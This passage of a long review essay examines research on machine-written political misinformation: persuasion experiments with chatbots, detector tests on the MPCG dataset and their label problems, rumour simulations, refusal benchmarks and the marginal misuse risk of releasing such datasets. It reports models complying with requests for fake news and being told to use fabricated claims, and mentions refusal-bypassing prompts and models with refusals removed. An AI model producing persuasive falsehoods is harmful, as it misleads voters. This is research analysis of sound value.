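That number combines the effect of the details with the effect of debating a machine. The gain from tailoring is the difference between GPT-4 with the details and GPT-4 without them. The original article also reported a significant gain in that comparison (P = 0.04), but an *Author Correction* in September 2026 withdrew the result because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 48.7 percent higher odds, with a 95 percent interval from 2.9 percent lower to 127.6 percent higher (P = 0.07). The experiment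 averaged 75 people in each of its 12 conditions, which was too few to settle whether tailoring helps.

Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to measure a small effect of personalisation, at least in conversations. They tried giving the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, training it on personal data such as age, gender and party, and using such data to pick the most promising reply. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the average persuasive effect, and no method added more than one point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points, over five times as much as personalisation.

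These results conflict less than they seem to, because a profile would add less to a conversation than to an article or post. A model writing a single message has only the profile to help it suit the reader, but in a conversation it can also use the person's replies. If a Tarnwick resident types "I only care about the children's section", the model can tailor its next message to that. Even without a profile, Chen and colleagues' models often responded to what participants had said, so a "non-personalised" chatbot is already fairly personal.

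The measured benefit of tailoring a message also depends on the baseline. *MisinfoEval* (2024), the later version of Gabriel and colleagues' draft, tested explanations of why a headline was true or false. Readers' helpfulness scores averaged 2.90 when the explanation suited their demographic group, 2.71 when it was generic and 2.61 when it was aimed at someone else. Tailoring gained 0.19 over the generic text but 0.29 over the mismatched text. An experiment that compares matched messages only with mismatched ones would show a gain about 50% larger, because the difference includes the harm done by a bad match.

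Ratings of a text's helpfulness or persuasiveness don't measure whether it changed readers' opinions. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a study in which political advertisements matched to personality had small gains in *perceived* persuasiveness, but readers may like a text that seems meant for them without being persuaded by it. Results reported as odds can also be confusing. If a debater has an even chance of increasing someone's agreement, 48.7 percent higher odds would raise that chance to about 60 percent, but this figure doesn't measure how much the person's agreement increases.

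The same survey sensibly notes that a persuader who knows the reader can always ignore that knowledge, so tailoring done well should never hurt. It is still unclear how much each kind of tailoring helps. GPT-4 conversations about conspiracy theories that participants already believed produced one of the more impressive results the survey lists. They reduced belief by about 21 percent, with effects still present after two months. GPT-4 was addressing each person's own belief, which is much more informative than knowing that someone is a British, left-wing Millennial, as in AI-TRAITS.

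Leite and colleagues cite *MisinfoEval* as evidence that personalised disinformation often convinces people more than generic disinformation. They seem to mean an experiment that appears in Gabriel and colleagues' January draft but not in the version they cite. The experiment is also weaker evidence than the citation suggests, because all of GPT-4's headlines were personalised and there was no generic group for comparison. The draft reports that the better a headline matched workers' own demographics, the worse they were at spotting it. It gives a p-value below one in ten million but not the size of the relationship.

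Even a weak relationship can produce such a p-value. With about 11,000 judgements, a correlation of only 0.05 would be enough, while with 1,000 it would have to be about 0.17. How well a headline matches also depends on who the reader is, so the targeted groups may simply have been worse at the task.

The evidence suggests that tailoring makes chatbots slightly more persuasive. It may help single messages more, but nobody has established by how much for false political claims. It is also less certain than it looked in 2025 that dense information persuades people more than tailoring does. When Chen and colleagues reused the instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, it made no overall difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 17.4 to 20.3 points with the instruction, but GPT-5 fell from 20.4 to 11.0. Attitudes did not change more in conversations where models cited more sources and numbers,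 but they did in those where models urged people to act. The urging could be a result of the attitude change rather than its cause, since a model may suggest calling a politician once someone already sounds convinced.

### Whether falsehood itself persuades

The writer of a false claim can make it as striking as necessary, which may make it more persuasive. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations in their study. Its ratings of a subset correlated well (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent of the claims as more accurate than not, but several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

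| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Picking replies that a second model predicted would persuade (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

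The third row shows that accuracy can improve without making the model less persuasive, and the fourth suggests that adding falsehoods does not make it more persuasive, even though the top two rows look like a trade-off between truth and persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of producing many claims quickly, and that the number of claims is what persuades people. They found no sign that inaccurate claims added persuasive power once they had accounted for the total number of claims.

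However, the fabrication test gives only weak support for that conclusion. The instruction made only 2.5 more claims in every hundred inaccurate, which is about one extra falsehood in every two conversations if each has 20 checkable claims. If a single falsehood were highly persuasive, this experiment would probably not have detected the effect.

If participants responded to the number of claims and not to their accuracy, then false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. Someone without a good true argument may therefore lose nothing by lying, at least until a fact-checker or someone better informed corrects the claims.

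Truthful text can persuade people. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), GPT-4.1 talked to 2,144 Americans about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, and was instructed to be persuasive but truthful. In the group with no warning about bias, 34.4 percent gave up the belief after three rounds. Everyone in the experiment talked to the model, so some of that change might have happened without it. Akbulut and colleagues' study offers a better comparison because it had a control group. In that study, a model told not to deceive was as persuasive on policy as one told to manipulate.

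None of this tests the kind of misleading claim that MPCG seems designed to produce. A chatbot could recite 20 facts like the Harbour claim about library spending, all chosen to flatter the mayor, and score close to 100 for accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues' 81 percent therefore doesn't measure how many claims left people better informed. If large numbers of facts do persuade people, a propagandist could exploit this by choosing facts carefully, without stating anything false.

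### A 20-word claim in a feed

Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study spent an average of nine minutes in conversation, whereas someone scrolling past an MPCG claim might look at it for two seconds. The participants were paid, but they stayed well beyond the two turns required for payment.

Their results allow very crude guesses about the effect of a single claim. A 200-word message moved opinions by 7 points, so a 20-word message would move them by 0.7 points if the effect shrank in proportion to length. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points and contained 5.6 checkable claims, which works out to about 1.7 points per claim. Across the team's eight persuasion strategies, each additional claim was associated with only 0.3 points more persuasion. So one claim, read as attentively as a paid participant would read it, might change the average opinion by roughly 0.3 to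 1.7 points out of 100. If that effect faded as the conversations' effects did, less than half would remain after a month.

Persuasion may not scale proportionally, and an inattentive reader would presumably be persuaded less. Effects this small also require large samples to detect. If people's opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a reliable test for a 0.7-point difference needs about 20,000 people in each group, though fewer if researchers also account for each person's earlier opinion. If a study with a few hundred participants found no effect, that would be very weak evidence that none exists.

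Some differences between a social media feed and an experiment could make a claim more persuasive. Readers of a feed may see the claim many times in different words, and a dataset with 15 versions per seed would make that easy. Goldstein and colleagues point out that their experiment showed people one article, while propagandists could use AI to show them many. Chen and colleagues leave open whether flooding social media would persuade people as well as conversation does. People also hold weaker views on whether a town's library is busy than on immigration. Factual beliefs like the one about the library could change by much more than 0.7 points, as beliefs about foreign policy did in the GPT-3 experiment.

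A claim from a visibly partisan source would probably be less persuasive to the other side's supporters. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned some participants that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and illustrated the strongest warning with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive beside one of that party's politicians. That warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent (interval 16 to 40 percent). These participants also rated the model as less persuasive, argued more and wrote more. MPCG's personas speak openly as partisans, so an Orchard supporter's post might please Orchard readers and mainly start arguments with Harbour readers.

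Sharing a false claim is a step beyond believing it. *MisinfoEval*, by Gabriel and colleagues, used a simulated feed in which participants had to like, share or flag at least three of five headlines. Before seeing any labels, they shared between 2 and 10 percent of the false headlines, depending on the group. Real users can ignore all the headlines they see.

The essay *Don't Panic Yet* argues that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections, partly because mass persuasion is hard, and that the large effects predicted for 2024 did not appear. The small numbers above fit that view of votes, although none of the experiments recorded how anyone voted. They are less reassuring about beliefs, because a post about Tarnwick's library could convince many residents that nobody goes there any more without changing the result of the next election.

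## What the datasets are used for and whether they work

Researchers use machine-written misinformation to train and test detectors, simulate how a claim changes as it spreads, check whether other models refuse to write it, and have people judge it in experiments. Chong and colleagues used MPCG mainly to test detectors. Their main result is that detectors that do fairly well on real PolitiFact claims do very poorly on rewritten ones.

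### MPCG's detector test

Six of the detectors were encoders, small language models that classify text instead of writing it. They had 110 million to 435 million weights, and the team trained them on 5,433 PolitiFact claims. The other detectors were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini, which the team used without further training. The team tried four prompts with each of these two models: a short one, a longer one with definitions, and both again with worked examples added.

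All the detectors labelled claims True, Half True or False, and judged each generated claim against the evidence from its seed's fact-check. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100 for the 678 seeds and the three rounds of generated claims.

| Detector | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 64.4 | 33.3 | 37.4 | 36.3 |
| BERT large | 65.8 | 35.9 | 37.9 | 35.4 |
| RoBERTa base | 67.0 | 35.0 | 37.8 | 36.7 |
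| RoBERTa large | 70.8 | 36.1 | 38.6 | 38.3 |
| DeBERTa base | 69.7 | 38.4 | 36.4 | 36.8 |
| DeBERTa large | 71.7 | 36.1 | 37.5 | 37.8 |
| Llama, short prompt | 61.2 | 44.4 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Llama, long prompt | 51.7 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 37.0 |
| Llama, short with examples | 56.0 | 39.7 | 41.7 | 38.3 |
| Llama, long with examples | 50.6 | 37.0 | 38.1 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, short prompt | 68.4 | 41.8 | 43.3 | 41.3 |
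| GPT-4o-mini, long prompt | 65.5 | 36.8 | 41.6 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, short with examples | 69.1 | 37.1 | 37.4 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, long with examples | 67.6 | 36.6 | 37.0 | 36.3 |

DeBERTa large, the best detector on the original claims, fell 35.6 points (49.7 percent) after one round of rewriting, from 71.7 to 36.1. The largest drop for a prompted model was 32.0 points (46.3 percent). Random guessing would score about 33 at best, so most of the encoders did little better than guessing.

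The scores levelled off after the first round. Chong and colleagues attribute this to the claims' wording, which changed mostly in the first rewrite. They describe the plateau as a limited form of robustness.

### The labels changed at the same time

The labels changed as well as the wording between the original claims and the first round. Chong and colleagues scored the detectors against PolitiFact's ratings on the original claims, but against labels from Llama on the generated claims. Llama supplied the labels in all three rounds, and the scores stayed roughly the same across them. One would expect this plateau if the new labels caused much of the initial drop in scores.

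The detectors' rankings also suggest that Llama had an advantage because it had produced the labels. With the short prompt, which differed from the one used for labelling, Llama ranked eleventh out of fourteen on the original claims but first in every later round. Harder claims are unlikely to have made a mediocre detector the best one.

A short calculation shows how much damage wrong labels can do. Suppose that a detector is right with probability *a*, and that a label is right with probability *q*. The detector gets credit when both are right. It also gets credit when both are wrong in the same way, which happens half the time that both are wrong, because there are two wrong labels to choose from. Its measured accuracy is therefore

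$$aq + \frac{(1-a)(1-q)}{2}$$

On the balanced original claims, DeBERTa large was right 71.2 percent of the time, and Llama with the short prompt was right 61.7 percent of the time. With *a* = 0.712 and *q* = 0.617, the formula gives 0.439 + 0.055, or about 0.49. Swapping the labels would therefore make a detector's accuracy appear to fall from 71 to 49 percent, even if the detector were as good as before.

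The corresponding score for DeBERTa large in the first round was 37.5, measured as average recall over the three classes, which equals accuracy when the classes are the same size. Label errors could therefore account for about 22 of the 34 points it lost.

The remaining 12 points matter more than they seem to, because wrong labels also shrink the measured difference between good and bad detectors. If 61.7 percent of the labels are right, a perfect detector scores only 61.7 percent and one that is always wrong scores 19 percent. DeBERTa's score of 37.5 percent would then correspond to a real accuracy of about 43 percent, far below 71 percent. The next table repeats the calculation for less accurate labels.

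| Share of labels that are right | Expected score if DeBERTa is as good as before | Real accuracy that would produce a score of 37.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 49 | 43% |
| 55% | 45 | 46% |
| 50% | 43 | 50% |
| 41% | 38 | 70% |

The 55 percent row uses Llama's accuracy on the original claims with the long prompt, which is closer to the labelling prompts because it also defines the labels. Label errors could explain the whole drop only if no more than about 41 percent of the labels were right, which is not much better than picking them at random.

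Llama's agreement with its own labels suggests that the top row is too favorable. Two independent raters who were each right 61 percent of the time would agree on about 45 percent of claims, which is roughly how often Llama matched its earlier labels. But both sets of labels came from the same model given different prompts, so it probably repeated some of its mistakes. Repeated mistakes increase agreement without making either set more accurate.

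The formula assumes that the detector and the labelling model make mistakes independently and that their mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong labels. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. If the two make the same mistakes on the same claims, they will agree more often than the formula predicts, which leaves more of the drop unexplained. If one tends to err towards True and the other towards False, they will agree less often. On these figures, label error could explain much of the drop, but not all of it.

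The mix of labels may account for a few more points. The original claims were split equally among the labels, but human raters called only 13 percent of a sample of generated claims False. If the whole generated dataset has that share of False claims and the rest are split equally between True and Half True, a detector that was still right 71 percent of the time in every class would have a lower macro-F1, about 68, because many of the claims it labeled False would be True or Half True.

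The encoders may also have learned to predict labels from the evidence alone. PolitiFact's evidence for a False seed often reads like a rebuttal, so an encoder could do well on the original claims by recognising that kind of text. It would then give every new version of a claim its seed's label. For example, if a persona wrote the true claim "Tarnwick library was closed for seven months", the encoder would label it Half True because the repair contract is in the evidence. Researchers could check for this by measuring how often the encoders' predictions for new claims match the ratings of their seeds.

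The most useful control would be to run MPCG's labelling prompts on the 678 original claims and score the detectors against those labels instead of PolitiFact's. The claims would be unchanged, so any drop in the detectors' scores would come from the labels alone. This would take Llama a few hours at most.

### Whether a stress test has to be realistic

Chong and colleagues compare MPCG to load testing, in which software engineers flood a website with artificial visits to find out where it breaks before real visitors do. The engineers aren't trying to imitate real visitors, so the comparison is a reasonable reply to anyone who objects that real partisans do not write like MPCG's personas.

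In *Many Ways to Be Fake*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026) defend their synthetic test on slightly different grounds. They argue that the writer's method is usually hidden and hard to measure in real-world fake news, but researchers can vary it deliberately in synthetic articles. Their articles follow techniques that people used in an earlier experiment on writing fake news with AI. They admit that political propagandists may work differently.

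The MANYFAKE dataset contains 6,798 fake news articles, written mostly by GPT-5 mini from claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined. The table covers the half of the dataset that had gone through successive revisions and shows what share of those articles three models identified as fake.

| Kind of article | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented from a topic | 10% | 67% | 92% |
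| Built around a false statement | 29% | 88% | 95% |
| True facts, slightly altered | 2% | 52% | 66% |
| True claim in the wrong context | 2% | 47% | 66% |
| True claim in an invented context | 2% | 56% | 78% |
| False story in the style of a real article | 12% | 64% | 75% |

Newer models did far better, and all three had the most trouble with articles that mixed true and false material. Wang and colleagues also say that reasoning improved detection, but it did so consistently only for Gemini. When GPT-5.1 reasoned first, it got better at detecting some kinds of article and worse at detecting others.

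MANYFAKE contains no real news, which is a serious weakness because, as with PerDisNews, a program that flagged everything would get a perfect score. GPT-4o's 2 percent could mean that it rarely labels anything fake. Comparing kinds of article is more informative than comparing models, because each model's general tendency to label articles fake is presumably about the same for every kind.

The load-testing reply addresses the complaint about realism but not the problem with the labels. It is clear when a website has crashed under artificial traffic, but when a detector's output differs from one of MPCG's labels, either could be wrong. A stress test with strange inputs can prove that a weakness exists, as long as the right answers are known. Researchers would also need realistic claims to estimate how often the weakness would matter.

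### Training detectors on synthetic claims

Generated examples have helped with some narrow tasks. Choi and Ferrara's synthetic tweets, for example, made a small model much better at matching real tweets to debunked claims. *SynClaimEval* tests a task closer to fact-checking, which is deciding whether a long document supports a claim.

*SynClaimEval* (Elaraby and Maheswari, 2025) used GPT-4o to summarise government reports, medical papers, meeting transcripts and stories. GPT-4o then used the summaries to write claims that the documents supported, and altered those claims to add unsupported details or contradict the source. Three people checked 540 of the claims and agreed with the intended label at least 97 percent of the time, whereas MPCG has no comparable check.

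The researchers then trained two small models on 4,000 of the claims and tested them on a synthetic set, UniSummEval and FinDVer. UniSummEval consists of summary sentences that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. FinDVer consists of 700 claims about long financial reports. The table gives F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Synthetic test | UniSummEval | FinDVer |
|---|---|---|---|
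| None | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Human-written examples | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Synthetic claims | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Both | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

On the financial claims, training on synthetic examples worked about as well as training on human-written ones, and using both worked best. With only 700 claims, a two-point gap between rows could easily be chance, but a ten-point gain over no training probably isn't. On UniSummEval, every kind of training in the table made Llama slightly worse.

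Qwen 2.5 7B scored higher before the synthetic training and gained less from it. Its UniSummEval score rose from 0.67 to about 0.70, but its FinDVer score fell from 0.66 to between 0.60 and 0.62. A model that can already do the task may learn little from claims of this kind.

The variety of errors in the training data also mattered. When Elaraby and Maheswari trained Llama on simple claims whose only errors were unsupported additions, it scored 0.50 on FinDVer, lower than before the training. Adding contradictions raised the score to 0.58. Training on a political dataset whose false claims all contain the same kind of error could similarly worsen a model's performance.

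Detectors trained on synthetic errors can work well on real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes detectors that look for false statements in reviews of scientific papers, trained on errors that a Qwen model had inserted into reviews. People then searched 1,161 real reviews and found 20 genuine errors, and a detector built on Qwen caught all of them. Changing the model that inserted the errors made little difference, so the detectors had apparently not just learned patterns specific to Qwen.

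The false alarm rate on the real reviews was 22.1 percent. If that rate applies to each review, the detector flagged about 250 sound reviews while finding 20 bad ones, so only 7 percent of its warnings were right. That many false alarms might be tolerable if an editor has time to check every warning, but it would be far too many for software that automatically labels people's posts as false. The sample also had only 20 errors, so the detector could plausibly miss as many as one in six.

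News detectors have a worse record. *MegaFake* reports that detectors trained on human-written fake news performed significantly worse on machine-written fakes, and vice versa. The same kinds of detector perform very well within the dataset. After training, Llama 3.1 8B reached 96 percent accuracy on the part written by a Llama model, up from 59 percent.

*SynClaimEval*'s detectors had a document to compare with each claim, while *MegaFake*'s had to judge each article from its text alone. Detectors are much more likely to rely on shortcuts in the second task, because the text rarely contains enough information to show whether the story is true.

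### Learning the style instead of the falsehood

If most of the false texts in a training set are machine-written and most of the true ones are not, a detector can get high scores by recognising machine writing. It will then miss false texts written by people and flag true ones that someone used a chatbot to tidy up.

*Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) found that detectors tended to call machine-written text fake even when it was truthful. The researchers reduced this bias by adding real news paraphrased by a language model to the training data, so that machine style no longer indicated that an article was fake.

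*MegaFake* includes truthful machine-written news, but it has about three machine-written fakes for every truthful article. It also labels as fake some real news stories that a model rewrote in a sensational tone, with instructions not to change their content. If the model followed those instructions, a detector trained on the dataset learns to label accurate stories as fake.

Style is a poor guide to truth even in human writing. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Potthast and colleagues in which style separated extremely partisan news from mainstream news fairly well (F1 of 0.78) but identified fake news poorly (F1 of 0.46).

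In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how badly detectors can fail. They arranged texts so that a superficial feature went with falsehood in training and with truth in the test. For example, false texts might be gloomy and true ones cheerful in training, and the reverse in the test. A detector that had learned to check facts would not be affected by the switch.

DeBERTa's average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 80.2 to 11.2 percent when the feature was ordinary rewriting by a language model. This is far worse than guessing between two labels, so the detector had learned to rely consistently on the feature. When the feature was emotional tone, the detectors improved by up to 26.7 percent on separate sentiment classification tests.

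The experiment is a worst case, because real misinformation will not usually reverse every pattern in the training data. But it shows that a model can score well on an ordinary test after learning almost nothing about truth.

The same rewriting lowered the accuracy of prompted models much less. Llama 3's accuracy fell from 58.8 to 54.8 percent, though it was low to begin with. MPCG's results look similar, since the encoders started higher than Llama and fell further.

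Wan and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by summarising each text before training and testing, to strip out everything but the content. This raised DeBERTa's accuracy under ordinary rewriting from 11.2 to 36.2 percent, still far below 80. Summarising would not help much with a claim like the Harbour supporter's, which misleads by omission.

The same confusion could affect studies of a model's internal activity. *JailNewsBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 had an F1 score of 68.2 when asked to tell its own fake articles from the factual originals. For open-weight models, a simple classifier that used their internal activity did significantly better than the models' own answers. This may mean that the internal activity distinguishes false articles from true ones even when the answers don't. But if journalists wrote the originals, the classifier might only have learned to recognize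 machine-written text. Adding truthful articles written by the same model would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Whether simulated rumours behave like real ones

MPCG also simulates how political claims evolve, and other projects were built mainly for simulation. In *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*, Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025) placed more than a hundred language-model agents in networks with up to thousands of connections. A rumour reached between 0 and 83 percent of the agents, depending on the network, the personas and the rules for passing on messages.

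Hu and colleagues call this a realistic simulation, but a model that can produce almost any outcome will match nearly every real rumour once someone chooses the right settings. The simulation would be more convincing if the researchers fixed the settings first and then predicted how far a particular rumour would travel.

Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, studied how repeated rewriting changes the content of news. GPT-4o rewrote ten short news articles 30 times in a row, in the voice of one of 21 personas. After each rewrite, another model checked how many of ten factual questions about the original could still be answered from the new version. The researchers averaged the number of questions that could no longer be answered across the rewrites. They called an average of up to one a "factual error",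 up to three a "lie", and anything higher "propaganda".

By this standard, 66 of the 210 combinations of persona and article counted as propaganda. The young parent persona did worst, losing an average of 5.48 answers. Experts and neutral news agencies kept the most facts.

The measure does not distinguish leaving out a fact from getting it wrong. For example, a Tarnwick parent might read an article about the library and tell a friend, "It's open again, and the children's section looks lovely." This is true, but it leaves out the cost of the roof, the name of the builder and the dates of the closure, so she could easily score as a propagandist. The young parent's high score may mean only that GPT-4o portrays parents as chatty. The design also passes each story through 30 copies of the same persona, although the team ran a second version with mixed personas.

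*How does Truth Evolve into Fake News?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) provides some real data for comparison. It used Snopes to collect 950 sets of three articles, each set containing a true account of an event, a fake one and a later version of the fake. Invented information was the most common change, both from the true account to the fake and from the fake to its later version. MPCG's instructions gave its personas less freedom to invent information.

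The later fakes were also slightly more positive than the earlier ones, by about 0.016 on a scale from −1 to 1. MPCG's claims showed a much larger increase. This supports the suspicion that most of the positivity came from the writing model's own tendency to write positively, rather than from anything about rumours.

Guo and colleagues took three simple detectors trained on the short statements in LIAR and tested them on the real articles. Accuracy was 2 to 4 points lower on the later fakes than on the earlier ones. The paper's introduction says the later fakes were easier to spot, which contradicts these results. MPCG's best detector lost almost 36 points in one round.

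The comparison is suggestive but weak, because these detectors barely worked to begin with. The one that caught the most fakes recognised only 21 percent of the true articles. The researchers also ordered the articles using links and archived pages, which do not prove that the writer of a later version copied the earlier one.

For a better comparison, researchers could start with fact-checked claims and collect later versions from social media, recording when each was posted, which post it replied to or copied, and some indication of the author's politics. They could then generate chains from the same claims and compare them with the real ones on how quickly the wording changes, how often someone adds a new fact, whether the claims get longer, and how often expert fact-checkers consider a version falser than the one before. They should tune the simulation on some rumours and test it on others.

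A simpler experiment would use people. Researchers could show a Democrat one of MPCG's seed claims with the same background, ask them to retell it in 20 words, pass the retelling to a Republican, and continue for three rounds. MPCG's claims rose five school grades in reading difficulty. If the human claims did not, that would be good evidence that the model is imitating a think tank more than a voter.

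### Refusal tests and human experiments

Datasets that test refusals contain requests for misinformation, and researchers count how often a model complies. Accurate true-or-false labels matter less here than in testing detectors, because a refusal is usually obvious. *JailNewsBench*, which covers several languages and regions, found that all the models it tested refused requests for fake news less often than requests for toxic or biased text. Developers can use such results to decide where safety training needs work.

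Counting only refusals can still be misleading. Wang and colleagues checked 480 of MANYFAKE's first drafts, and only 7 were refusals. Another 7 described their story as fictional, and 17 corrected the false statement they were supposed to promote. A test that only separates refusals from other replies would count those 24 drafts as failures, although a corrected story may help a reader more than a refusal.

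Machine-written items are also convenient for experiments on people, such as Goldstein and colleagues' study of propaganda. Participants are unlikely to have seen the items before, and researchers know who or what wrote each one. Researchers can also produce true and false items in similar styles, which is hard to do with text collected from the internet.

*Interrupting the Chain* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether items were true and whether a machine had written them. They judged 75.1 percent of the machine-written fake items to be fake and 65.8 percent of the machine-written true items to be true. They recognised 58.6 percent of the fake items as machine-written, and 44.6 percent of the true ones.

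The researchers conclude that truthful machine-written text is especially hard to identify as synthetic. But every item in this comparison was machine-written, so the percentages measure only how often people answered "machine". People may have given that answer more often when a story seemed false, making the same association between falsehood and machine writing that misleads the detectors.

An experiment with human participants needs far fewer items than a training set, so researchers can have every item checked by hand. That makes it a safer use of synthetic claims than MPCG's detector test, which relies on more than 10,000 labels that no fact-checker has reviewed.

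## What misuse the datasets could add

Anyone who can download a dataset to train a detector can also post its contents online. This makes MPCG, PerDisNews, AI-TRAITS and VEX-Bench dual-use research, which is meant to do good but whose products can also do harm. That alone doesn't make them dangerous, because the same falsehoods may be easy to get elsewhere. A more useful measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could do without it.

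Suppose someone wants 1,000 posts attacking Tarnwick's mayor. If a chatbot will write them for five dollars, a free dataset of similar posts saves five dollars and perhaps an afternoon, but if every chatbot refuses, the dataset could save weeks of typing.

### What each kind of release would add

| What researchers release | Who could gain | What that person can already do |
|---|---|---|
| Generated texts | Someone with little money or skill who wants ready-made posts | Ask a chatbot for new ones about current events |
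| Prompts | Someone whose requests a model keeps refusing | Use a model that refuses less often |
| Code | Someone who wants thousands of texts and can't program | Have a chatbot write the code |
| Narrative lists | Someone looking for old stories to revive | Read fact-checkers' websites |
| Persona lists | Someone writing for an unfamiliar audience | Ask a chatbot to describe that audience |
| Models with refusals removed | Someone who wants no company to see the requests | Download a version that already exists |

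Ready-made texts probably add the least. Leite and colleagues paid about $2,919 for the 598,752 AI-TRAITS texts that came from commercial models, or about half a cent each. At that price, MPCG's 10,170 claims would cost about $50. The texts also become outdated. AI-TRAITS reuses false narratives from earlier collections, while a propagandist usually wants to write about this week's news.

Narrative lists become outdated, and fact-checkers have already published many of the stories in them. A persona list could help a foreign operator who knows little about, for example, rural American voters. But the descriptions in PerDisNews came largely from other language models, so the operator could produce similar ones in minutes.

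Code saves more labour than the datasets do, but chatbots can write code too. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), users in one campaign asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social media platforms. Anyone who can get such code from a chatbot can surely also get a script that sends the chatbot 10,000 requests.

A prompt that gets models to comply is more useful the more often they refuse without it. The 2024 models in AI-TRAITS complied with 78.2 percent of requests that named no audience. The newer models in VEX-Bench refused 68 percent of plain requests to invent a false article, and 85 percent of plain requests to make a true one misleading. The two projects worded their requests differently, so comparing these figures gives only a rough measure of change. If refusals have become more common, however, a published prompt that still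 works is more useful to propagandists than it was in 2024, and also to developers, who can train their models to refuse it.

A model with its refusals removed gives its users secrecy that a dataset does not, because no company can see what they do with a downloaded copy. Such versions of open-weight models already circulate, so another weak one adds little to the risk of misuse, though removing the refusals from a much stronger model could add a lot.

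Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an early argument of this kind in a March 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. LLaMA, Meta's first model of that name, had just leaked, and many experts expected an explosion of scams and disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that models almost as capable had been available for years, with no documented malicious use outside research.

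If each dataset is judged only against what is already public, each may add little risk even though the whole series adds a lot. Researchers should therefore also ask what a propagandist could do if nobody in the field published such material.

### What it costs to write and to check an article

VEX-Bench, a September 2026 test by Huang and colleagues, measures how much checking work machine-written misinformation creates. The team chose 60 topics from recent news in health, politics, public safety, finance, identity groups and the environment. They asked seven models to invent an article on each topic and to turn a factual article into a misleading one. They made each request in seven ways, one of them plain, for a total of 60 × 2 × 7 × 7 = 5,880 attempts, including refusals.

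An LLM judge, GPT-5.2, scored each usable article from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. The table gives simple averages over the seven ways of asking, on a scale up to 100.

| Dimension | What a high score means | Invented | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkability | Many specific claims that someone could prove wrong | 91 | 91 |
| Harm | Severe or irreversible harm if people believed it | 53 | 51 |
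| Source credibility | Names well-known institutions and an authoritative outlet | 68 | 74 |
| Imposter legitimacy | Looks like real journalism | 65 | 66 |
| Verification cost | Checking needs experts or data that isn't public | 58 | 51 |

The rewritten articles kept their originals' sources, so they looked more credible. The invented articles would take more effort to check. An AI agent with web search tested the claims in both and found support for about 63 percent of them in the rewritten articles and 26 percent in the invented ones. A fact-checker who looks up three statements in a rewritten article could easily find all three correct and stop checking.

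The scores describe how an article looks to someone deciding whether to check it. The judge's agreement with the two human raters, who did not look anything up, ranged from tentative to reliable by the usual standard and was highest for source credibility. The agent more often failed to find enough evidence for articles with high verification-cost scores, which is a good sign that those scores reflect real difficulty in checking an article.

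The benchmark's overall score is less convincing because it partly counts some refusals twice. Huang and colleagues multiply the share of attempts that produced a usable file by the share that the model did not refuse, and then by the average of the five dimensions. For plain requests to invent an article, this gives 0.421 × 0.319 × 57.6, or 7.7 out of 100. But a refusal written as ordinary text lowers both shares, and counting refusals only once could raise the score to as much as 18. Double counting barely lowers the scores of methods that models rarely refuse, so it exaggerates their lead.

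Huang and colleagues also compared the cost of writing each article with the cost of having the agent check it.

| Writing model | Writing (US cents) | Checking (US cents) | Checking ÷ writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.07 | 16.76 | 16 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.11 | 16.61 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13 |
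| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Average | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12 |

The ratio of 169 reflects Grok's price more than the burden on fact-checkers. Checking an article costs 15 to 22 cents, whichever model wrote it. If a model wrote for free, the ratio would be infinite, but fact-checkers would have no more to check.

The absolute costs are small. Even if all 5,880 attempts had succeeded, checking every article would have cost about $1,050. Web searches made up around two-thirds of the checking cost, and their price could fall.

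These costs, though, are for an agent that could use only public web pages. Human checkers cost far more. Niwa and colleagues paid $7.50 per claim for human labels, which is about 500 times the cost of writing an average article. The articles that are expensive to check will be the ones an agent can't settle, because someone has to telephone an expert or ask for a document.

### Whether writing or distribution limits propaganda

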